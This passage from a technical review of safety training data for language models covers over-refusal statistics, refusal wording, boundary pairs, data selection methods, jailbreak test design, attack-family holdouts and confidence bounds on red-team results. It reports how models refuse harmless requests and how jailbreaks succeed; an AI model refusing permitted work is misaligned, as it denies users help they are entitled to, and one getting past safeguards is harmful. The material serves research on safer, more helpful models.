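The matched examples gave a much better balance but also led to a few more harmful answers. In these results, over-refusal still remained above its starting level on all five tests, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that it fell below that level.

The general examples also did surprisingly badly, leaving a model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems. General data has worked much better in other experiments. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, for example, a large share of ordinary conversations kept over-refusal down to 6%. The training setup here may therefore understate how much general data helps. The scoring, which searched responses for set refusal phrases, adds some further uncertainty.

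Matched data also reduced over-refusal in reinforcement learning, but with a larger loss of safety. When matched examples replaced general ones, over-refusal on the OR-Bench hard subset fell from 98.5% to 57.1%, while harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

How closely the examples matched mattered a lot. Training on the versions with one detail dropped, instead of the closest rewrites, raised refusals of everyday requests from 21.1% to 54.6% and lowered harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 8.0% to 3.5%. The harmless examples that best reduce over-refusal are therefore also the most likely to weaken correct refusals.

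### The effect of a stock refusal

The wording of the refusals matters as well as that of the prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split each training refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that followed. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four pretrained models on 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' data and 1,024 Alpaca examples, changing only the form of the responses to the harmful prompts.

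The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless look-alikes come from XSTest and a similar test, OKTest. A judge model counted partial refusals as refusals. The last two columns show how often the model complied with harmful requests from two benchmarks.

| Training response to a harmful prompt | Harmless look-alikes answered | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 40% | 2% | 2% |
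| Stock refusal in the middle of the reasons | 55% | 3% | 3% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 56% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 46% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 65% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 75% | 4% | 5% |

The usual refusal, an apology followed by an explanation, caused the most over-refusal. Removing the apology increased the share of harmless prompts that the model answered by 25 percentage points, with only a small increase in harmful answers. Explanations that named the requested action worked better still, perhaps because the model can learn from them which part of the prompt is the problem.

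Models trained on these small datasets all answered fewer of the harmless prompts than Meta's chat version of the model, which answered 83%. Meta's version also complied with 7% of the AdvBench requests, somewhat more than the others did.

A fixed opening causes much of the over-refusal, even when the opening itself isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only response, the model answered 45% of the harmless prompts instead of 65%. It answered 55% with fifteen different refusal statements, compared with 40% with a single repeated style. One plausible explanation is that a fixed opening makes the whole decision depend on the first token, so a single alarming word in the prompt can change it.

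Another experiment tied the effect to particular words. The team took the reasons-only data and added a stock refusal only to prompts containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. With "shoot" as the word, the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%. The team repeated this with "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal" in all four models. In all 20 cases, the version trained with stock refusals for a word had the lowest or joint-lowest answer rate on harmless prompts containing that word. Each rate comes from only 50 prompts, so the consistency is more convincing than any single result.

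The refusals also spread to other words. Llama answered 60% of the harmless "money" prompts after reasons-only training, but only 42% after training with stock refusals for any of the other four words.

### What more refusals do

Training on more bare refusals made over-refusal worse in all four models. The table shows the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that each model answered after training on different numbers of safety examples.

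| Model | Training response | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stock refusal only | 46% | 32% | 25% | 18% |
| | Reasons only | 65% | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | Stock refusal only | 55% | 47% | 46% | 43% |
| | Reasons only | 76% | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Stock refusal only | 54% | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| | Reasons only | 68% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Stock refusal only | 42% | 37% | 25% | 19% |
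| | Reasons only | 71% | 70% | 58% | 56% |

In all four models, training on reasons alone reduced the harm from larger volumes of safety data. It protected Llama, but the other three still lost between 9 and 15 points.

The extra refusals made Llama barely safer on direct requests. It already complied with only 3% of AdvBench after training on 256 bare refusals, so another 1,792 could improve that rate by a few points at most. Meanwhile, the share of harmless prompts it answered fell by 28 points. Meta saw a milder form of this trade-off in Llama 2.

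The growing share of refusals in the mixture may explain part of the rise in over-refusal, as it did in the past-tense experiment. If the general data stayed at 1,024 examples throughout, safety examples rose from 20% to 67% of the mixture.

Reasons-only training held up reasonably well against jailbreaks. On four sets of harder prompts, Llama complied 20% of the time after reasons-only training, 21% after training on full refusals and 25% after training on bare refusals. But the responses can be less clear. When asked how to blow up a house, the reasons-only model began by calling it "highly illegal and dangerous" but never explicitly refused.

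Developers can reduce over-refusal by putting reasons before the refusals in the training data. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 pretrained models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 200 harmful prompts and 1,800 ordinary ones. Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's safe prompts when its training refusals began with reasons written by GPT-4, and 64% when they had no reasons. It complied with no more than 1% of the harmful prompts in either case.

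Asking a finished chat model to reason before it answers can reduce over-refusal even without new training. In the same study, this raised the share of safe prompts that Gemma 7B answered from 52% to 68%. But the model generates more text for every request, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

### Refusals that spread beyond their topic

Training a model to refuse questions about one subject can make it refuse questions about others. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on their completed set of political refusals. Its refusal rate on requests for political manipulation rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three general safety benchmarks, which cover much more than politics, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

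Over-refusal on XSTest also rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the apparent safety probably came from the model learning to refuse almost anything suspicious, rather than from safety transferring from one topic to many. Training on only the harmful part of WildJailbreak similarly increased refusals of disguised harmless prompts.

Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal, and the reduction was larger when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers itself. With about 5,000 harmless prompts answered by another model, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2%. It was 5.2% when Qwen3-8B answered the same prompts and a judge model confirmed that the answers weren't refusals. In a second version of the experiment, the same change lowered over-refusal from 25.2% to 4.4%. Unsafe responses became slightly more common.

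Self-generated answers may work better because they show the model its own normal behaviour, so the training doesn't also have to change its style. However, the comparison changed both the source of the answers and the checking, so it can't separate their effects. Repeating some of the team's runs with a different random seed changed XSTest over-refusal by up to 8 points, so the second result is more reliable than the first.

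### Boundary pairs

General harmless data doesn't teach a model where a particular line between harmless and harmful requests falls. For that, López-Ávila and colleagues used boundary pairs, each made up of a harmless and a harmful prompt on the same topic. In one pair, about Australia's refugee policy in 2020, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying it out, and the harmful one asks for an argument that the enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many people would consider the second request ordinary political speech. The team treats where to draw the line as each developer's choice, not a fact about harm.

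Adding 4,986 harmless prompts from such pairs had a large effect on 1,539 new pairs.

| Result on new pairs | Without boundary data | With boundary data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) |

The model made 443 fewer needless refusals and missed 64 more harmful requests, or about one for every seven refusals avoided.

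The improvement was mostly limited to the topic the boundary data covered. In a separate comparison, boundary data cut needless refusals on the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but over-refusal on XSTest remained at 13.2%. In a second model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, needless refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest results got slightly worse. A developer would therefore probably need boundary pairs for every sensitive subject, so coverage is a problem for harmless data too.

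To correct mistakes about wording, the team built another 11,955 harmless prompts of 18 kinds, including double meanings, figures of speech, satire and legal terms. These reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The paper's main text reports fewer unsafe responses, but a figure caption reports more. A rise is more plausible because the rate of unsafe responses was already close to zero with refusals alone.

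### A small number of borderline prompts

Training methods that make refusals stronger can have a greater need for borderline examples. Youliang Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, developed decoupled refusal training, which teaches a model to break off a harmful answer at any point. It uses recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, which switch from a harmful answer to a refusal, and adds a term to the loss that raises the probability of "Sorry" after every token of a harmful answer:

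$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log P_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})$$

Here q is the harmful prompt, r̂ is a harmful answer to it, and r̂_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t. A 400-token answer gives the model 400 chances to learn the switch instead of one.

With 3,000 harmful prompts and 60,000 ordinary examples, this method cut the average success rate of six attacks on Llama 3 70B to 8.8%, from 70.6% with standard refusal tuning. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline prompts reduced over-refusal to 18.0% and raised attack success only to 13.2%.

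This is a large improvement for 200 examples, but it probably overstates what they would achieve elsewhere. The examples came from XSTest, and the team tested the model on the rest of that handwritten set, so the model could have learned patterns that XSTest prompts share. If all 200 were safe prompts, only 50 safe ones remained for the test, and an over-refusal rate of 18% would mean nine refusals, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

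### FalseReject

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a much larger training set, with about 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, in 44 categories. One language model extracted people, places, objects and ideas from existing toxic prompts. A second used them to write prompts that seem dangerous but aren't, and a third judged whether each prompt was safe. The process kept a prompt only if at least one model from a separate group refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. Otherwise the second model tried again with the feedback.

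Each training response separates the safe and unsafe meanings of the request, answers the safe one in detail and explains the concern about the unsafe one. Safe-completion training uses a similar idea, rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 from FalseReject. The results below are for Llama 3 8B. "General" data comes from Tulu 3, a broad instruction set, and "reasoning" data comes from OpenThoughts, a collection of worked solutions.

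| Training data | FalseReject test | OR-Bench hard subset | AdvBench, safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 57.4% | 44.6% | 100% |
| General and FalseReject | 98.8% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Reasoning | 97.3% | 98.3% | 17.1% |
| Reasoning and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two columns show the share of harmless prompts that got a useful answer. For the model trained on general data, the gain on FalseReject's own test was about twice the gain on OR-Bench. This suggests that some of the gain on FalseReject came from learning the dataset's style, so the OR-Bench result is a better guide to how the model will handle new prompts.

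The last two rows are more surprising. A model trained on reasoning data alone answered most harmful requests, but adding harmless prompts with careful answers to the training data made it safe on the AdvBench test. This suggests that a model can learn some caution from examples that contain no flat refusals.

However, the scoring makes all these results look better than they are, because it counts a safe partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave every user a cautious partial answer would score 100% on both, even though someone with an innocent question might find the answer evasive.

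### Choosing between two models

Which of two models is better depends on their error rates, how common harmful requests are, and how serious each kind of mistake is. In the boundary-pair experiment, Model A was trained without boundary data and Model B with it. If we assume that every harmful request a model doesn't refuse gets a harmful answer, Model A answers 8.12% of harmful requests and refuses 32.94% of harmless ones, while Model B answers 12.28% and refuses 4.16%.

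Let h be the harmful share of all requests, and let k be the cost of one harmful answer, measured in needless refusals. If m is the share of harmful requests that a model answers and r the share of harmless requests that it refuses, the average cost per request is

$$\text{cost}=h\,k\,m+(1-h)\,r$$

Setting the costs of the two models against each other shows that Model B is better when

$$k<\frac{0.3294-0.0416}{0.1228-0.0812}\times\frac{1-h}{h}\approx 6.9\times\frac{1-h}{h}$$

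The table gives the expected mistakes in 10,000 requests.

| Harmful share | Harmful answers, A | Harmful answers, B | Needless refusals, A | Needless refusals, B | B is better if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 406 | 614 | 1,647 | 208 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 81 | 123 | 2,965 | 374 | 62 |
| 1% | 8 | 12 | 3,261 | 412 | 685 |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Model A is the better choice if one harmful answer is at least as bad as seven needless refusals. In a service where 1% of requests are harmful, it is better only if one harmful answer is at least as bad as 685 needless refusals. Fewer than 3% of Model A's refusals in that service would be correct, compared with about 18% of Model B's.

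Many developers would probably set k well below 685 for a misleading campaign speech, but they might set it in the millions for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the second case, Model A would be the better choice despite its annoying behaviour. It is therefore hard to justify a single setting for all harms.

Both models would refuse far fewer harmless requests in practice, because the error rates in this example come from prompts close to the boundary and most real requests are nowhere near it. The example also doesn't account for attackers trying again after a refusal, which makes a small difference in the rate for one attempt larger over many.

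### Over-refusal in released models

Released models can have far lower over-refusal rates than these experimental ones, at least on their developers' own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports how often three 2025 Claude models refused harmless requests on potentially sensitive topics in Anthropic's test. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%, Opus 4.1 0.13% and Sonnet 4.5 0.05%. Most of Opus 4.5's mistaken refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

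Users could notice the difference between even these small rates. Over a million such requests, a rate of 0.23% means 2,300 needless refusals, while 0.05% means 500. None of these rates are comparable with results from XSTest or the OR-Bench hard subset, because those benchmarks use prompts chosen to provoke refusals.

Anthropic reports mixed results for its newer models. It describes Claude Opus 5 as having "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model". On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, it says Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

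A separate classifier can also block a harmless request, whatever the model has learned. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyberattacks, and accepts that they will block some harmless or borderline uses. The classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Better refusal data for the model would not stop these blocks, which depend on the classifiers' own training data and thresholds.

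## Choosing a smaller set, and testing whether it is large enough

If coverage matters more than size, a developer should be able to keep the informative examples in a large dataset and drop the rest. Tan and colleagues partly did this with their composed set of 14,000 examples, though they chose its proportions by experiment. Other teams have used automatic selection to cut pools of tens or hundreds of thousands of examples to between 1,000 and 30,000.

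### Selecting prompts by the features they activate

Li and colleagues used interpretable features to build Less is Safer, a dataset of 2,400 examples. Half are harmful prompts with safe responses, and half are harmless prompts that look harmful.

To choose the harmful half, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any piece of text. Many features match a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes. The team ran safety prompts and general Alpaca prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded which features each prompt activated. They then scored each feature j by how much more often it appeared in the safety prompts:

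$$\text{Score}(j)=\log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}}-\log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

Here p_j is the share of prompts in each set that activate the feature. This score gives more weight to rare harms than a simple difference in frequency would. For example, a feature that appears in 50% of safety prompts and 40% of general ones scores only 0.4, while one that appears in 0.5% and 0.01% scores 3.9, even though its difference in frequency is much smaller. The team counted every feature with a positive score as safety-related.

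A greedy algorithm then built the set one prompt at a time. At each step it took the prompt that would add the most new safety features per word:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x \frac{\text{new safety features in } x}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

The division by length keeps the algorithm from favouring long prompts, which activate more features. A 17-word question about corporate fraud and legal loopholes ranked 8th out of 18,773 prompts, while a 212-word prompt that repeated one theme, the justification of violent protests, ranked last.

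For the harmless half, the team started from 1,200 OR-Bench prompts and had a language model rewrite each one to look more dangerous. A rewrite passed if the safety classifier Qwen3Guard labelled it unsafe or controversial but a stronger model judged it harmless. In one case, the first rewrite asked how to track a public official's private schedule, and the stronger model rejected it as stalking. The next asked how to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval, and it passed. An experienced reviewer accepted 91% of a sample of 200. The classifier's label is only a proxy for refusal, so these prompts might not all make a chat model refuse.

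### What 2,400 examples achieved

The team fine-tuned the same Llama 3.1 model separately on several datasets. The model had been trained on Alpaca to follow instructions but had no safety training. The table gives some of the results.

| Training set | Examples | Unsafe answers to disguised requests (SALAD-Bench) | XSTest declined | FalseReject declined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 3.2% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 82.3 |
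| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 1.4% | 56.4% | 44.5% | 64.3 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 18,773 | 1.2% | 59.2% | 36.7% | 67.0 |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 33.1% | 12.4% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| WildJailbreak, full | about 262,000 | 14.9% | 6.4% | 48.7% | 79.4 |

The last column combines both kinds of error:

$$F_1=\frac{2RP}{R+P}$$

R is the share of harmful prompts that drew no unsafe answer, averaged over six test sets. P is the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, averaged over five benchmarks. The model trained on Less is Safer had the highest F1, but it refused more than a third of XSTest's safe prompts, over five times as many as the model trained on all of WildJailbreak.

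The F1 result on Llama also depends on which over-refusal tests are averaged. Li and colleagues based their method of writing harmless prompts and responses on FalseReject, then used FalseReject as one of the five tests. Without it, WildJailbreak leads Less is Safer by 82.4 to 79.5. On a second model, Qwen 3.5 9B, Less is Safer leads by 87.1 to 79.7 with FalseReject and 86.1 to 83.8 without it. The team also tuned the training settings for a set of 2,400 examples and used the same settings for every dataset, which may have disadvantaged the larger ones.

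The benefit of extra data depended on the dataset and the starting model. On Llama, training on the full WildJailbreak set instead of a random 2,400 examples more than halved unsafe answers to disguised requests. Adding TRIDENT-Edge's other 16,000 examples made almost no difference, because 2,400 already made the model refuse nearly every harmful prompt, along with most of XSTest's safe ones. On Qwen 3.5, the full WildJailbreak set led to slightly more unsafe answers to the same disguised requests than the random subset did (12.3% against 10.7%).

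### What the selection contributed

The better balance on Llama seems to come mainly from the harmless prompts, which TRIDENT doesn't have. Training on 2,400 selected harmful prompts alone lowered F1 to 60.3, below the 64.3 for a random TRIDENT-Edge subset of the same size. Training on 2,400 of the harmless prompts alone gave 77.0. Selecting the harmful prompts therefore didn't improve F1 in this comparison.

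A separate test gives better evidence for the selection method. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core in five ways and trained at a tenth of the earlier learning rate, partly because the lower rate showed the differences between datasets clearly. With selection by features per word, 10.0% of answers to SALAD-Bench's disguised requests were unsafe, compared with 19.7% with random selection and 17.8% with K-means, a standard method for grouping similar prompts. With heavier training and twice as many random prompts from the same pool, only 2.5% were unsafe, so choosing prompts well may matter most when training is light.

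Selection takes little compute once the pool exists. At the reported 10.7 milliseconds per prompt, one GPU could run the autoencoder over both source pools in about 18 minutes. Fine-tuning took 0.99 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 289 for WildJailbreak's original recipe, although that recipe also includes a large general dataset.

But the 2,400 examples came from pools of about 19,000 harmful prompts and 80,000 harmless ones, which other teams had already generated and filtered. Selection therefore reduces the amount of training but not the work of collecting the data. A developer with a new policy or an unusual language would still have to build the pool.

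### One thousand examples with reasoning

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) made an even larger cut. The team gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. For each request, they gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a written policy for the relevant kind of harm, and it produced a chain of reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The team then repeatedly removed examples from the most common combinations of source and harm until 1,000 remained.

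They used the set to fine-tune reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. SafeChain is an earlier safety dataset that also includes reasoning.

| Training data | Safe responses, average of four tests | Safe responses, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 67.1% | 63.6% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 70.6% | 69.2% |
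| STAR-1 method, 1,000 with lower scores | 83.9% | 74.0% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 93.3% | 87.6% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data raised the average by 3.5 points, while choosing higher-scoring examples made with the STAR-1 method raised it by 9.4. Comparing STAR-1 with SafeChain doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the responses also differ. The team also didn't train on all 41,000 of their own examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety the other 40,000 would have added.

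Training on STAR-1's 1,000 harmful requests was enough to make two models much safer, but not to teach them which requests were safe to answer. On average, they failed to properly answer 31.1% of XSTest's safe prompts. Adding up to 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones reduced this to 21.9%, with the familiar trade-off that the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Preference pairs that point in different directions

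*DOG-DPO* applies selection to preference pairs. It represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, so two pairs with similar differences should teach roughly the same lesson. The method then looks for a set S of pairs with large differences that point in varied directions, by maximising

$$\log\det(L_S+\varepsilon I),\qquad L_{ij}=q_i\,q_j\,K_{ij}$$

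Here q_i measures the strength of pair i, K_ij is the similarity between pairs i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. For two pairs of strength 1, the determinant is 1 − K². It is 0.99 when their similarity is 0.1 but only 0.19 when it is 0.9, so a near-copy adds little.

The source pool had 259,000 pairs from five public datasets. The next table gives the average attack success rate over four tests, one of which used AutoDAN's automated search.

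| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| Random 10,000 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| Random 30,000 | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| Selected 10,000 | 4.4% | 23.5% |
| Selected 30,000 | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

The selected 10,000 pairs did far better than a random 30,000 on both models. The improvement did not come from refusing more often. With 30,000 selected pairs, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.7% for Llama and 22.3% for Gemma, slightly lower than with random pairs.

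Variety mattered more than strength in choosing pairs. When the team ranked pairs by strength alone, the AutoDAN attack's success rate rose from 2.9% to 21.4%. They suggest that strong pairs are often easy, so the model learns little from them.

The results for random subsets also show that a learning curve can flatten before the model has reached its limit. On Llama, tripling a random set from 10,000 to 30,000 pairs lowered the attack success rate by only 0.2 points, but training on the full pool brought it down to 2.3%. The full run also made over eight times as many updates as a run with 30,000 pairs, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

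### Drawing a learning curve

Like Kim and Kim, a developer can test whether a set is large enough by training on subsets that double in size, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. Each subset should contain the previous one and keep the same mix of harms, disguises and harmless prompts. The general data and training settings should stay fixed.

Doubling the safety data also changes its share of the mixture and the number of updates. One check is to train on a smaller subset for more passes, so that both runs have the same number of updates. If the results match, the extra training explains the change, rather than the extra examples. Each size needs at least two or three runs with different random seeds, since a new seed alone changed XSTest over-refusal by up to 8 points in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiments.

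The curve should show both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate, because they can level off at different sizes. In Kim and Kim's results for bare refusals, harmful answers were already rare at 256 examples, while over-refusal kept getting worse. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, over-refusal fell almost to zero as the training set grew from 500 to 3,000 examples, with little effect on other abilities. The paper suggests this was because the larger set covered a wider range of harmful and harmless prompts. A developer who stopped adding data when the attack success rate levelled off would have too many refusals in the first case and too few examples in the second.

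Li and colleagues drew such a curve to choose the size of their own set. With harmful prompts alone, the share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% at 600 examples to 1.00% at 1,000 and 0.70% at 1,800, while over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13%. They concluded that the model had essentially converged by 1,000. With 2,000 test prompts, though, the last two rates correspond to 20 and 14 unsafe answers, and that difference could easily be chance.

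The test prompts also came from the same pools as the training data. With 1,200 examples of each kind, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of these prompts and over-refused on 1.4%. On outside tests, the final model gave unsafe answers to 12.5% of S-Eval's disguised requests and declined 34.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. The final model was trained with different settings, so the difference in test prompts may not explain the whole gap. But a curve can level off once the model has learned all it can from its own data source, even if it still fails on prompts from elsewhere.

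### Holding out whole families of attack

A random split between training and test data makes this problem worse for disguised requests. If a dataset has twenty prompts built on one jailbreak template, the split will probably put some in each set. The test then measures how well the model recognises a template from its training data.

The remedy is to leave out every example of one kind of attack, train on the rest, test on the missing kind, and repeat for each kind. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this procedure to test a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Each round kept one of four attack families out of both training and validation. Excluding the family from validation matters because a family used to tune the detector's settings is no longer unseen. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the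 missing families. That suggests the four families had a lot in common, so the detection rate could be lower for attacks that differ more.

The result therefore depends on what counts as a family. Two attacks with different names may work in similar ways, and leaving only one of them out of training would make the test too easy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) groups attacks into families by how they get past a model's safeguards, then divides the families into categories and specific types. A developer could use this scheme to hold out a whole category instead of one type. MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, also keeps the exact set of attacks secret, which makes it harder to train for the test.

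The underlying requests also need separating. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) rebuilt a public set of jailbreaks with 850 different requests because every prompt in the original made the same request and only the added text varied. A model that refused every prompt in the original might just have learned to refuse that one request.

Holding out families can also show that some data is unnecessary. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* worked about as well when trained on direct requests alone as when trained on jailbreaks too. A version trained only on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.3% of attacks, and one trained only on machine-optimised jailbreaks rejected 97.2%. Over-refusal was between 10.1% and 11.4% for all four versions.

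### Attacking the finished model

An attack family left out of the training data can still be outdated, since its prompts may target the weaknesses of an older model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) avoids part of this problem in training by collecting jailbreaks that the target model itself answers, even though it refuses the same request when it is stated plainly. This gave between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The test prompts came from two other sources, one of them a set of human-annotated jailbreak attempts.

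A stricter test is to attack each trained model from scratch. The developer runs the same search methods against every model on the learning curve, with the same number of attempts, and has skilled people try to break the final version. If scores on the fixed tests improve with more data but new attacks keep succeeding at the same rate, another batch of similar examples probably won't help. The successful attacks can go into the next training set, but the developer then needs new ones for the next test.

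### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a model gives no harmful answers to 100 test prompts. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For n clean tests, it is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 tests, p_max is about 3%. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it to judge the risk of complications that haven't yet occurred.

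| Clean tests | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that a model that fails once in every thousand prompts has a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and a 59.4% chance on AdvBench's 520. The largest test suite in that review has 2,100 prompts, too few to establish a failure rate of 0.1%.

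These limits apply to the smaller datasets too. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on STAR-1 gave no unsafe answers on StrongREJECT, but its true failure rate could still be almost 1%. In *DOG-DPO*, a perfect result on 200 HarmBench prompts is consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%.

A single failure makes the required test much larger. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, 4,700 with one, or 6,300 with two. The developer should fix the number of tests in advance, because testing until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence wrong. The bound applies only to prompts like those tested, so 3,000 direct requests without a failure do not establish the same bound for disguised requests.

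Rewordings of the same request aren't independent tests. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 requests in 10 versions each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 545 independent ones. If none of them fails, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.55%, rather than 0.1%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

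### Comparing two dataset sizes

Telling two models apart usually takes more prompts than people expect. To detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent test prompts. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real difference.

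| Failure rates | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | about 290 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 5% and 3% | about 1,500 |
| 5% and 4% | about 6,700 |
| 50% and 48% | about 9,800 |

Detecting a two-point gap takes far more prompts when rates are near 50% than when they are near zero, because rates near 50% vary more from one sample to the next. This fits the warning in *evalci* (2026) that a two-point gap in accuracy on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

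Many comparisons of safety datasets use much smaller tests. *DOG-DPO* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 selected pairs had an attack success rate of 3.5% on WildJailbreak, compared with 7.0% for 30,000 random pairs. That test has 200 prompts, so the rates amount to 7 and 14 successful attacks, and the difference could be due to chance. On AutoDAN's 520 prompts, the rates were 0.2% and 6.5%, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

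Developers need fewer prompts if they give both models the same ones and compare the results prompt by prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose one model fails on 5% of prompts, the other fails on 3%, and both fail on 2%. Exactly one model fails on 4% of prompts, and the comparison needs about 780 prompts instead of 1,500. If the models' failures were independent, pairing would barely reduce the number needed.

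Sampling several responses to each prompt and averaging the results reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a model's answers to the same question typically vary more than results vary with the choice of questions. Averaging can let a paired test detect differences several times smaller. The average is right for comparing two models, but it understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying until one response is harmful.

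### Errors by the judge

These calculations assume that the judge model labels every response correctly. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that one evaluator may count a response as a successful attack while another does not. Changing the judge between two points on a learning curve could therefore produce a difference that looks like an effect of the data.

Suppose the judge catches a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If the true failure rate is R, the measured rate is

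$$R_J=tR+f(1-R)\quad\text{and so}\quad R=\frac{R_J-f}{t-f}$$

Feng and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 62% of the harmful responses in one of their test sets. At that detection rate (t = 0.62) and with no false alarms (f = 0), showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 4,800 tests with nothing flagged, instead of 3,000. False alarms make the failure rate look higher than it is. If f is 1%, a perfectly safe model would have about 30 of 3,000 responses flagged, and someone would have to read them before the developer could claim a rate as low as 0.1%.

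The values of t and f are estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures them on a small set of human-labelled responses, then makes the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in these estimates. The set needs to include enough harmful responses. If only four of 200 are harmful, the estimate of how often the judge misses harm will be very imprecise.

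## Replacing pairs with written rules and graders

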